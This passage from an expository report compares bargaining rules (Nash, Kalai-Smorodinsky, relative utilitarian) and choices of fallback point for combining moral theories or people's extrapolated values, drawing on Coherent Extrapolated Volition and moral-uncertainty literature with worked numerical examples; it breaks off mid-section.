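# Choosing the fallback and the bargaining rule when extrapolated value systems bargain

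## What is bargained over, and what has to be chosen

A value system is a set of values complete enough to compare possible outcomes. Some value systems are fully worked-out moral theories, such as total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness. Others consist of what a particular person would care about after learning more and thinking longer, which philosophers call idealized or extrapolated values. Value systems conflict, and sometimes one course of action has to take several of them into account. One proposal for such cases, which draws on economics, is to treat the value systems as if they were negotiating and do what they would agree to.

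That deal depends on two choices as well as on the values. Whoever sets up the bargain has to choose a fallback, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree, and a bargaining rule, which is the formula that picks one deal from the many possible ones. Either choice can greatly change the result.

### Extrapolated values and where they diverge

The best-known proposal for acting on extrapolated values is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which asks what goal people should give a superintelligent AI, supposing they knew how to give it one. Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A honours his decision, but he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would have wanted his volition. Under the proposal, the AI should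 estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to being who they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. It should then act on the wishes that agree, which is why the title includes the word "coherent".

Extrapolating Fred's wish for a diamond in a box takes few steps and has one obvious answer. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what code he would write for a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of education first, and Yudkowsky grants that different possible histories of Fred would probably end in different AIs, an unpredictability he calls "spread". The result also depends on the procedure, since several reasonable definitions of extrapolation might each settle into a different final definition that is best by its own standard. Yudkowsky was not worried by this as long as all of them led somewhere good. Horne (2022), in *Too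 many cooks*, treats the same multiplicity as a serious problem for the view that a person's idealized self determines what the person ought to do, because there are too many ideal selves to give a determinate answer.

Different people may diverge even further. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a reference website, says it is unlikely that all humans embody the same implicit moral questions, so two people might each expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree. Nobody has extrapolated a volition in this sense, so we can only guess how much the results would differ, but a plan that works only if they all agree is fragile.

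Yudkowsky's policy is mostly that an AI should not act where people's extrapolated wishes disagree. If those wishes agree that the AI should not destroy them but differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone. The 2004 version requires more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely".

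Staying out works for pizza because everyone can have their own. It helps much less when only one thing can happen and doing nothing is itself one of the disputed outcomes. The Arbital account gives a small example of this kind, in which two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one sort. The helper should look for a juice that both like. If there is none, the helper should find one that the first person likes and the second is lukewarm about, and "flip a coin or something to decide who wins". This is already a rudimentary bargain with a lottery, but the account doesn't specify the coin's odds or how little the second person can like a juice before it is ruled out.

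### How bargaining entered

The tools for a less rudimentary bargain came from work on moral uncertainty, where someone has to act without knowing which moral theory is true. The most popular approach, called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, copies the standard treatment of risk. Each theory assigns every option a number for its choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The agent multiplies each number by her credence in the theory, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

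Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who has a fortune to give away. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If she gives *d*% of the money to deworming and the rest to soup kitchens, the expected choiceworthiness of her gift is 260 + 0.8*d*. This increases with *d*, so she should give everything to deworming.

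The sum, however, adds one theory's numbers to the other's as if both used the same unit. If we double every number the second theory assigns, it still ranks all donations, and all gambles over donations, as before. But the expected choiceworthiness is now 460 − 0.8*d*, and Jane should give everything to the soup kitchens. Her decision therefore depends on an exchange rate between the two theories. Some defenders of the approach believe that a universal scale of choiceworthiness exists and would supply this rate, while critics think rival moral outlooks are too different for any such scale to exist.

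The weighted sum has drawn other complaints. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing the smallest insect is as bad as killing a human. The theory could dominate the decisions of someone with hardly any credence in it, because the stakes it assigns are so large. They also point out that a weighted sum has trouble recommending compromises and tends towards options at the extremes. In Jane's case, for example, one charity gets the whole fortune under either exchange rate.

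Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post describing joint work with Toby Ord, suggests a different approach, a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, on the pretence that the vote only sets the odds of a lottery. A theory's influence depends on its number of delegates, so the scheme needs no exchange rate between theories. A small delegation can still win on the matters it cares about most by giving way on others. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of her income to reducing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom presents the parliament as a kind of metaphor, and as somewhat under-determined.

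Newberry and Ord trace the parliamentary approach to 2006 and give it its first formal statement, but they still describe a family of possible solutions that differ in their voting methods and in how motions get onto the agenda. Majority voting can also produce cycles. With three equal blocs of delegates, two thirds can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, instead used bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how parties divide the gains from cooperating. Unlike methods that use only each theory's ranking of the options, bargaining theory takes into account how much better each party considers one option than another. Their 2019 draft became a working paper in 2023 and appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. In the draft, they tentatively judged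 their proposal inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but it is still the clearest statement of what a bargain among value systems would involve.

The parliament has also been used to model extrapolated volition. The Arbital account cites it to explain why an animal-rights activist need not seize control of the AI to see animals protected. A minority that cares intensely can concentrate its influence on that one issue, and most of humanity would probably gain little from hurting animals. The parties here are people's extrapolated values rather than Bostrom's moral theories, but the formal problem is the same. Yudkowsky had earlier expressed reservations about building compromise into the AI's starting procedure. If changing the procedure requires compromise, then compromise is almost impossible to remove later, even if everyone's considered values would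 favour something better.

### The parts of the problem

To illustrate the definitions, suppose two value systems, P and Q, must agree on project X, project Y, neither project, or a lottery among these options.

| Option | Worth to P | Worth to Q |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

P and Q are the parties, and the numbers are their utilities. Q's 0.3 for X means that Q considers getting X for certain exactly as good as a 30% chance of Y and a 70% chance of nothing. This standard way of deriving numbers from preferences is due to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It fixes the ratios between differences in utility, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Q's utilities for nothing, X and Y could as well be 5, 8 and 15, much as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. So although P's favourite and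 Q's favourite both score 1, X may not matter as much to P as Y does to Q. The table contains no information about how the two compare, so a bargaining rule has to work without it.

The options include lotteries, which each party values at their expected utility. A lottery that yields X with probability *t* and otherwise Y is worth *t* to P and 1 − 0.7*t* to Q, so a fair coin flip between X and Y is worth 0.5 to P and 0.65 to Q. On a graph with P's utility on one axis and Q's on the other, the options fill a triangle whose corners are X, Y and nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt require the set of options to be bounded and convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents. Allowing every lottery guarantees that the set is convex.

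Allowing lotteries makes the model less realistic, because the model distinguishes options only by their expected utilities. If a donor's two moral theories each value their favourite charity in strict proportion to the money it receives, then splitting the money evenly is equivalent to tossing a coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people drawn to splitting would be just as happy with the coin toss, and they count this against the bargaining approach.

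The edge of the triangle from X to Y is the Pareto frontier, the set of options that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off. Every other point in the triangle includes some chance that nothing happens, and moving that chance to Y helps Q without hurting P. Along the frontier the parties' interests are opposed, since each percentage point of probability moved from Y to X gives P 0.01 more and Q 0.007 less. Only the value of *t* remains to be settled.

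In real cases it can be hard to decide how many choices to include in one bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to give a million dollars to the homeless or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours work on extinction, and common-sense morality, which strongly favours not killing and slightly favours the homeless. If she takes the decisions one at a time, each is a direct conflict between two options. If she takes them together, the theories can trade, and she can let the two die and fund work on extinction. This package scores 9 on both theories, while each theory's favourite package scores 10 by its own lights and −10 by the other's. Newberry and Ord see the same advantage in bundling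 but also a practical problem, which is that the widest bundle, covering every choice in a lifetime, is far too complicated for anyone to work through.

Each party also has a weight, its share of influence. For moral theories the natural weight is the agent's credence. For extrapolated people it might be a head count, and the Arbital account proposes equal weight for everyone now alive. A commenter on that page replied that a rich person might claim weight by current influence and a traditionalist might want the dead included, and saw no option that stands out enough to settle the dispute. The weights can also enter at different points. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt build them into the bargaining rule. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the rule unweighted and let credence determine how much each theory owns before the bargaining begins, so the weights enter through the fallback.

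Some value systems cannot take part in the bargaining. The model needs each party to rank gambles by expected utility, which excludes theories with circular preferences and theories that treat risk differently, such as one that judges a gamble solely by its worst possible result. It also excludes theories that only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, because they don't rank acts by degree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this awkward, because a person may have some credence in such theories, and they do not know how to adapt bargaining theory to include them. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation. Bargaining removes the need for a common scale between value systems, but each system still needs a scale of its own. This applies to extrapolated people too. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions has no utility function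 over pizzas, and if the extrapolation does not remove such circles, that person has no utilities to enter in the table.

The example still lacks a fallback and a bargaining rule, and its designer has to choose both. The bargaining rule takes the utilities, the options, the weights and the fallback, and returns one outcome. The main candidates are the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the fallback, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the relative utilitarian solution, which maximizes the sum of the rescaled utilities.

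### What the fallback does

The fallback, which economists call the disagreement point, affects a bargain in two ways. First, it rules out every deal that is worse than the fallback for any party. Suppose that in the example the fallback were an even chance of Y or nothing, worth 0 to P and 0.5 to Q. It would rule out any lottery giving X a probability above about 71%, because Q would get less than 0.5. If the fallback were nothing for both parties, it would rule out no point on the frontier, since even X gives Q 0.3.

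The fallback also affects each party's bargaining strength, so it can change the outcome greatly even when it excludes nothing. A house-seller who already has a good offer can hold out for a better price than one who must sell by Friday. In general, the party that loses least by disagreement is in the stronger position, and rules that measure gains from the fallback tend to move the deal in that party's favour.

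There is no fact about what would happen if value systems failed to agree, whereas in a wage negotiation an economist can try to estimate what disagreement would bring, perhaps a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, and that the task is to select a fallback that makes the resulting theory satisfactory. The same goes for extrapolated values inside an AI, where disagreement would lead to whatever the designers had programmed for that case. The fallback is therefore a design choice, and it is an uncomfortable one because a designer who picks it for its results needs a standard for good results that does not come out of the bargain.

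Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention three possible fallbacks: a lottery over which theory gets its way, a point that combines the worst outcome for each party, and doing nothing. Yudkowsky's policy of leaving contested matters alone can serve as a do-nothing fallback. Kaczmarek and colleagues reject all three suggestions and use what would happen if each theory spent its own share of the agent's resources as it liked. Both approaches use versions of the Nash solution, but under Kaczmarek and colleagues' approach Jane splits her fortune 60 to 40 between deworming and soup kitchens, a result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's approach does not guarantee. Kaczmarek and colleagues attribute the difference to the fallback.

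A fallback affects the outcome only through a bargaining rule. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both P and Q, but that alone does not determine what they should settle on, and a rule that adds up rescaled utilities need not use the fallback at all. This report therefore covers the rules first, beginning with the one most of this literature has adopted, and then the fallbacks.

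## The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash published his solution in 1950, for two people who can both gain by cooperating in more than one way. Until then, economists tended to think that the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). Nash assumed that the two people were fully rational and equally skilled, so the outcome depended only on the options, each person's preferences over gambles, and the fallback. A bargain between value systems has the same three elements, so the solution applies with little adjustment.

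### Four axioms and a product

Nash began with four conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable outcome should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. The first is scale invariance: multiplying all of one party's utilities by the same positive number does not change the outcome. The second is Pareto optimality, which means that the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier. The third is symmetry, which means that parties in identical positions end up with equal utilities. The fourth is independence of irrelevant alternatives: deleting an option that the rule did not pick should not change what it does pick. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who adopt the rule for moral uncertainty, find all four plausible.

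The example of P and Q shows how these conditions can settle a bargain. Suppose P and Q have equal weight and the fallback is doing nothing. The lottery between X and Y is worth *t* to P and 1 − 0.7*t* to Q, where *t* is again the chance of X. Scale invariance lets us multiply P's utilities by 1.4 and Q's by 2. The lottery is then worth 1.4*t* to P and 2 − 1.4*t* to Q, which add up to 2 for any *t*.

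Suppose the parties could go beyond X, up to an option worth 2 to P and 0 to Q. This enlarged problem is symmetric, because the parties have 2 units to divide and both get 0 if they fail to agree. By Pareto optimality and symmetry they must get 1 unit each, so 1.4*t* = 1 and *t* is about 0.71. This solution doesn't use the imaginary options beyond X, so by the fourth axiom we can remove them without changing it. P and Q therefore settle on a 71% chance of X and a 29% chance of Y.

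Nash's general proof uses the same method. Any convex set of options can be rescaled in this way, and the rescaling always leads to the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the fallback.

Symmetry suits parties of equal weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt want credence to make a difference, so they use a standard generalization that raises each gain to the power of the party's weight. If party *i* gets utility u_i from an option and d_i from the fallback, and has weight p_i, the rule picks the option with the largest value of

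(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

among the options that leave nobody below the fallback. With equal weights this gives the same choice as Nash's original rule.

An advantage of putting the weights in the exponents is that a person with 60% credence in a theory gets the same answer if she lists it as two identical theories with 20% and 40%, since *x* to the power 0.2 times *x* to the power 0.4 is *x* to the power 0.6. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that following one's favourite theory lacks this property, because a theory split in two may no longer rank first. Similarly, if 60 people share one set of extrapolated values and 40 share another, a product over all 100 people selects the same option as a product over the two value systems with weights 0.6 and 0.4.

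If any party gains nothing, the product is zero. So if some option lets every party gain, the Nash solution also gives every party a gain, however small its weight.

### The example with any weights

Let P have weight *p* and Q the rest. The rule then maximizes *t*^*p* × (1 − 0.7*t*)^(1 − *p*). Shifting a little probability from Y to X raises P's gain by some percentage and lowers Q's by another. At the maximum these percentages, each multiplied by the party's weight, cancel out:

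*p*/*t* = 0.7(1 − *p*)/(1 − 0.7*t*)

This simplifies to *t* = *p*/0.7. With equal weights *t* is about 0.71, as before. One more percentage point of X would then add 1.4% to P's gain and take 1.4% from Q's. The table gives the plain product of the gains for several lotteries.

| Chance of X | Worth to P | Worth to Q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| 71% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.357 |
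| 90% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.333 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

P does better than it would from a fair coin toss, even though the weights are equal, because Q loses only 0.7 of a unit if its tolerable second best, X, replaces Y, while P would lose a whole unit by getting Y, which is worthless to it. So a party does well under this rule if the others don't much mind its favourite. At *p* = 0.6 the chance of X rises to 86%, and from *p* = 0.7 upwards P always gets X.

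The outcome is fairly sensitive to the utilities. If Q valued X at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the chance of X under equal weights would be 63%, and at 0.4 it would be 83%. Nobody knows how to measure an extrapolated value system's utilities to one decimal place, so the precision of the 71% is somewhat misleading.

### What scale invariance buys and what it costs

If we put Q's utilities on the alternative scale of 5, 8 and 15, Q's gain from the lottery is 10 − 7*t*, ten times what it was. This multiplies the product for every lottery by the same factor, 10 to the power of Q's weight, so the same lottery is still best. Doubling one theory's numbers redirected Jane's whole fortune under expected choiceworthiness, but it has no effect under the Nash solution, so nobody needs to find an exchange rate between value systems.

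Kaczmarek and colleagues use this to resist fanaticism, the problem that the theory about killing insects illustrated. They imagine a donor who is almost sure that she should pay for malaria nets, but who has a tiny credence in a religion on which a rival charity saves souls from eternal damnation, which is astronomically better than saving lives. A weighted sum multiplies the tiny credence by the astronomical number. In the Nash product that number cancels out, and the religion's influence depends on its small exponent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt agree that the Nash rule resists fanaticism better than expected choiceworthiness does, but deny that it is immune, because a low-credence theory can still win if the fallback is much worse for the theories opposed to it.

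The same cancellation can also remove information that matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is on a par with cannibalism. If eating meat is fine, she only slightly prefers it to vegetarian food. Many people would say that she should abstain, since she would be risking a grave wrong for a slightly nicer dinner. But if these are the only two options, and each view's fallback is the option it ranks lower, the Nash solution is a lottery in which she eats meat with 60% probability. The rule doesn't account for the choice being trivial on one view and grave on the other. It can do so only when the bargain includes more options or decisions, because each theory's scale then shows which of them matter most according to that theory.

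### Support from models of haggling

Nash's axioms leave out how the parties reach their deal. Economists have since modelled the process, and some of their models lead to the Nash solution. In the best known, the parties take turns making offers until one accepts. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two versions. In one, the parties want to settle because they dislike delay, and in the other, because the talks might break down. Each version has only one equilibrium in which nobody relies on threats they would not carry out. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, this equilibrium approaches the Nash solution, provided that the utilities and fallback used to calculate that solution match the source of the pressure.

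Suppose that P and Q haggle in this way, and that each refusal carries a 10% risk that the talks collapse and nothing happens. Each party offers the other exactly what it could expect from refusing. P proposes a 75% chance of X when it moves first, and Q proposes 68%. Q has no reason to refuse P's offer, because a 90% chance of getting its own proposal is worth the same to Q. If the risk of collapse falls to 1%, the proposals move to 71.8% and 71.1%. The two proposals always have the same Nash product and lie on either side of the maximum, so they close in on it as the risk shrinks.

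The model also shows that an alternative to a deal can set a minimum for someone's share without being the fallback from which gains are measured. In the survey by Binmore and colleagues, two equally patient people divide a dollar, and either can refuse an offer and take an outside option. If they can exchange offers very quickly, each gets about 50 cents. An outside option worth 40 cents to one of them changes nothing, because the threat to take it isn't credible. An option worth 60 cents raises that person's share to 60 cents. If we instead used the 40 cents as that person's fallback in Nash's formula, with 0 for the other person, their share would be 70 cents.

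It is doubtful that much of this matters for value systems, which never make offers. The same survey warns that the theory of haggling has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. Someone choosing a rule for value systems is much closer to an arbiter than to a haggler. Kaczmarek and colleagues do give some reason to think the models are relevant, since they suggest that a decision procedure should reflect what real defenders of the theories would do if they had to act together. But real negotiators are under pressure from delay or the risk of collapse, and the designer would have to invent that pressure for value systems.

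The weights are another difficulty. In the basic model of dividing a dollar, a party gets more than half by being more patient than its opponent. A 60% credence in a theory isn't a measure of patience, so the models support the equal-weight rule better than the weighted one.

Other procedures lead to other rules. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) designs a game whose equilibrium is a relative utilitarian solution. Each player proposes an option and claims how good it is for everyone, and a sceptical player can reject it for a lottery whose odds depend on the claim. He also cites an earlier game that produces the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Alternating offers are more natural than either game, since people haggle that way in markets. The Nash formula would be a good shortcut for a designer who had already decided to simulate haggling between value systems, but the models give much less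 reason to choose haggling in the first place.

### Aversion to risk across value systems

Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it into a sum:

p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂) + … + pₙ log(uₙ − dₙ)

The option that maximizes the product also maximizes this sum. The sum resembles expected choiceworthiness, with the logarithm of each theory's gain in place of its choiceworthiness. Multiplying one theory's utilities by ten only adds a constant to the sum, so it doesn't change which option is chosen.

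Logarithms grow more and more slowly, so going from 1 to 2 adds as much as going from 2 to 4. Economists use functions of this shape to describe people who dislike financial risk. The Nash solution similarly penalizes options that are very good according to one value system and poor according to another. With equal weights, a change that halves one party's gain is an improvement only if it more than doubles the other's. If the losing party has a weight of 10%, an increase of about 8% in the other party's gain offsets the loss.

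Kaczmarek and colleagues describe this as a tendency towards equal division. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of only 12, though both pairs add up to 8. Strictly speaking, the parties' gains can't be called equal without a common scale. If we triple the second party's numbers, the pairs become 4 and 12 against 2 and 18, and the rule still prefers the first. Rescaling doesn't change the proportions, so moving from the first option to the second still halves one party's gain and increases the other's by only half.

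Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a small example to isolate the attitude to risk. An agent has equal credence in two moral theories and also thinks the world is equally likely to be in either of two states. The table lists the value of two acts, first under theory 1 and then under theory 2.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| b | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

Act a has an expected utility of 1.5 on both theories. Act b is worth 2 on the first and 1 on the second. If the theories' numbers are comparable as they stand, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5, and the agent should be indifferent. With a fallback of 0 for both theories, the weighted Nash products are 1.5 for a and about 1.41 for b, so the Nash solution favours a. (The 2019 draft prints 0.58 and 0.5, which are the base-2 logarithms of these products.)

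Overall, though, each act has a 50% chance of being worth 2 according to the true theory and a 50% chance of being worth 1. In act a the uncertainty is about the state of the world, and in act b it is about which theory is true. The Nash solution penalizes only uncertainty about which theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this undesirable, because an option that is a gamble between an excellent and a terrible result according to every theory can score as well as one that is safe according to every theory.

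Their complaint seems stronger for moral theories than for people. At most one of the rival theories is true, and it is hard to see why an agent should treat uncertainty about ethics more cautiously than uncertainty about facts. But if the parties are the extrapolated values of two people, both people exist, and act b favours one of them in every state, so choosing a seems more like ordinary fairness than timidity.

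### Do unchosen options matter?

Critics of Nash's axioms have mostly objected to the fourth. In the derivation above, we added imaginary options beyond X and then deleted them. Suppose the furthest of these were a real project Z, worth about 1.43 to P in the original units and nothing to Q. The Nash solution would be 0.71 for P and 0.5 for Q with or without Z. With Z, each party gets half of its best possible result. Without Z, P gets 71% of its best possible result and Q still gets half.

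Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised this kind of worry in their 1957 textbook on game theory. If the most that a player can attain changes, the player's "levels of aspiration" may change too, and perhaps the deal should change with them. On this view, P should get less once Z is unavailable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not treat the axiom as beyond question, and they think the worry has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. Moral theories don't have aspirations, but one could still think that the fair way to measure a party's concession is against the best result that party could have had.

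In the axiom's defence, a rule that responds to aspirations can reward extreme proposals. P could improve its deal by proposing Z, a project that is worthless to Q and that the parties will not choose.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt defend only a weaker condition, that options off the Pareto frontier should make no difference. In their example, a grant-maker, Abdullah, is torn between a utilitarianism that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient animals. He has three serious applications: cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, and the eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans. A fourth applicant wants to inject rats with thousands of random chemicals in the hope of curing migraine. This proposal is worth 0 on the first theory and −50 on the second, so he would never choose it, and he should choose among the others as if it had not arrived. The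 Nash solution satisfies this condition as long as the proposal doesn't change the fallback. The condition doesn't answer Luce and Raiffa's objection, however, because Z is on the frontier.

### The conflict with expected utility

A more basic objection concerns the independence axiom of expected utility theory, a different condition with a similar name. Under this axiom, if L is better than M, then a gamble that yields L with some probability and otherwise N must be better than the same gamble with M in place of L. A lottery between two options can therefore never be better than both.

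The Nash solution breaks this condition in the running example. The lottery between X and Y has a product of 0.357, which is higher than X's 0.3 and Y's 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a similar violation but don't count it as an objection in itself. Any theory that really differs from maximizing expected choiceworthiness has to break at least one axiom of expected utility.

An awkward consequence of the violation is that an agent who reapplied the rule after each draw would keep drawing and never start either project. Suppose P and Q run their lottery and it selects Y. If the project hasn't started, the options are the same as before, so the rule again ranks the lottery above Y. It also ranks the lottery above X, so drawing X would lead to another draw too. To use the rule, the agent has to apply it once and commit to the result.

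Two manuscripts dated April 2024 and posted to a preprint server in September 2026 extend the objection. Peitler calls a bargaining rule rational if its choices could be those of a single decision-maker who obeys the axioms of expected utility. Such a decision-maker never strictly benefits from randomizing, so her choice without lotteries should still be among her best options when lotteries are allowed. The Nash solution fails this test with P and Q because it selects X without lotteries but rejects X in favour of the 71% lottery when lotteries are allowed. Peitler proves that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also fails.

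Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that both rules conflict with independence using only convex sets of options. Nash's original theory covers only such sets, so a defender could otherwise object that Peitler's test needs a version of the rule for sets with gaps. In the proof, an arbitrator has one prize for two people. Both rules select a fair coin toss and reject giving the prize outright to either person, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the toss to each of these. But if the toss is better than giving the prize to the first person, independence implies that giving it to the second is better than giving it to the first. The same reasoning applied to the second person implies the reverse, a contradiction. Peitler and Schlag describe the conflict as well known and include the proof for completeness. The two papers mainly add a positive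 case for relative utilitarian rules, which satisfy the conditions that the other two rules fail.

The coin toss is usually defended as fair because it gives both people an equal chance. Peitler answers that much of its appeal comes from things the theory should set aside. People may enjoy being treated even-handedly, but this makes a public toss a better outcome than a secret one, so we should imagine the toss in secret to exclude that enjoyment. A toss is also useful for breaking ties, which a rational arbitrator can do after judging the options equally good. And it restrains a biased arbitrator, whereas the theory assumes an unbiased one. Peitler adds that the American Arbitration Association reports clear decisions for one side in over 94.5% of its cases. This is weak evidence, because a commercial arbitrator often has facts and contracts that favour one side, and a choice between value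 systems may have nothing comparable.

Peitler's first answer works especially well for moral theories, which can't resent losing a secret toss. But he assumes that the bargain should reflect one coherent set of preferences, and the Nash solution's supporters don't have to accept this. Kaczmarek and colleagues think that the aim under moral uncertainty is a good compromise between theories rather than an optimal gamble on which one is true. Someone who shares that aim may accept the violation as one of its drawbacks, but anyone who wants the final decision-maker, whether a person or a machine, to be consistent in the expected-utility sense has a good reason to look for another rule.

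### The comparison with expected choiceworthiness

In a 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared the Nash solution with a version of expected choiceworthiness that also needs no prior exchange rate. This version rescales each theory's numbers to have the same spread before taking the weighted sum. The authors judged that the two approaches handle options off the Pareto frontier roughly equally well. They thought the Nash solution's greater resistance to fanaticism might be an advantage, but they weren't sure that fanaticism is a mistake.

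The draft tentatively decided against bargaining because of two problems with the Nash solution. It has a peculiar attitude to risk, and its recommendation can depend on whether an agent makes her decisions separately or together, as in Jenny's case. When the fallback is each theory's worst outcome, under this rule Jenny should toss a coin for each decision if she makes them separately, but choose the compromise package if she makes them together. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this second problem as long as every theory treats the two issues as separable.

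The published 2024 paper is more favourable. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that the bargaining model performs in many of the ways people had hoped a moral parliament would, but so does the rescaled version of expected choiceworthiness. It now seems to them "an open question" which of the two is better. The older verdict still circulates because the abstract on the Global Priorities Institute's page for their working paper repeats it.

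## The Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions

The other two main rules rescale each party's utilities so that the best result the party could have had counts as 1, which puts the value systems on a kind of common scale. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then equalizes the parties' rescaled gains, while the relative utilitarian solution maximizes their sum. If P and Q have equal weights and the fallback is inaction, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives a 59% chance of project X, and the relative utilitarian solution gives X for certain.

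### Equal fractions of the largest possible gain

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed their solution in 1975. Each option is a point on a graph with P's utility on one axis and Q's on the other. The ideal point, which is usually out of reach, is where both parties would get their best possible results at once. The solution is the point where a straight line from the fallback to the ideal point crosses the Pareto frontier.

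In symbols, let d_i be party i's utility from the fallback and m_i the most it could get. The solution is the point on the frontier where

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by ten leaves its fraction unchanged, so this rule, like Nash's, needs no exchange rate between value systems.

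In the running example, both parties get 0 from inaction and could get at most 1, so the line contains the points where their utilities are equal. If *t* is again the chance of X, then *t* = 1 − 0.7*t*, so *t* is about 0.59. P and Q therefore settle on a 59% chance of X and a 41% chance of Y, which is worth 0.59 to each. Compared with the Nash solution, Q gains about 0.09 and P loses about 0.13.

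The definition of m_i varies between papers. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies how agents in distant parts of the universe might cooperate, takes m_i to be the best result among all the options. Pivato's *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (2007) rescales utilities in a similar way but counts only options that leave nobody below the fallback. The difference doesn't affect P and Q when the fallback is inaction. If the fallback were an even chance of Y or nothing, the chance of X would be 42% under Treutlein's definition and 36% under Pivato's.

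### Why a party should not lose from better prospects

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced independence with monotonicity. Suppose the options change so that P's best possible result stays the same but, for any utility P might get, Q could get at least as much alongside it as before. Monotonicity requires that Q not end up with less. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that, given the three shared axioms, monotonicity singles out the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution just as independence singles out Nash's.

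To see how the Nash solution breaks monotonicity, suppose we add a project W worth 0.7 to each party. Both rules now choose W. Then suppose someone redesigns X so that Q values it at 0.65 instead of 0.3, with no change for P. Q's prospects have improved, but the Nash solution switches to the new X with certainty, and Q's utility falls from 0.7 to 0.65. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution switches to a 74% chance of the new X and a 26% chance of Y, which gives each party 0.74.

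This seems to me a fair complaint against Nash's rule, and it doesn't depend on parties having feelings about their prospects. It would be odd if discovering a version of X that Q dislikes less made the outcome worse by Q's values. Treutlein finds the complaint less persuasive. He grants that supporters call the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fairer, but he thinks fairness between two parties means splitting the gains equally or according to power. An equal split makes sense only if the parties have a common currency such as money, and value systems have none.

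In exchange for monotonicity, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lets options that nobody will choose change the deal. Project Z, for example, is worth 1.43 to P and nothing to Q. Adding Z raises P's best possible result, so the same fraction of that result is now a larger gain. The solution moves from 0.59 for each party to 0.71 for P and 0.5 for Q, although Z has no chance of going ahead. The rule still satisfies a weaker form of independence, which Peitler says it shares with Nash's rule. Removing an unchosen option makes no difference as long as every party's best possible result stays the same.

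### More parties and unequal weights

With three parties, there may be no efficient option that gives everyone the same fraction of their full gain. Suppose a third party, R, values X and Y at 1 and nothing at 0. Any lottery between X and Y gives R its full gain, but none gives both P and Q theirs. All three get the same fraction only if the outcome is certain to be nothing, and that fraction is 0.

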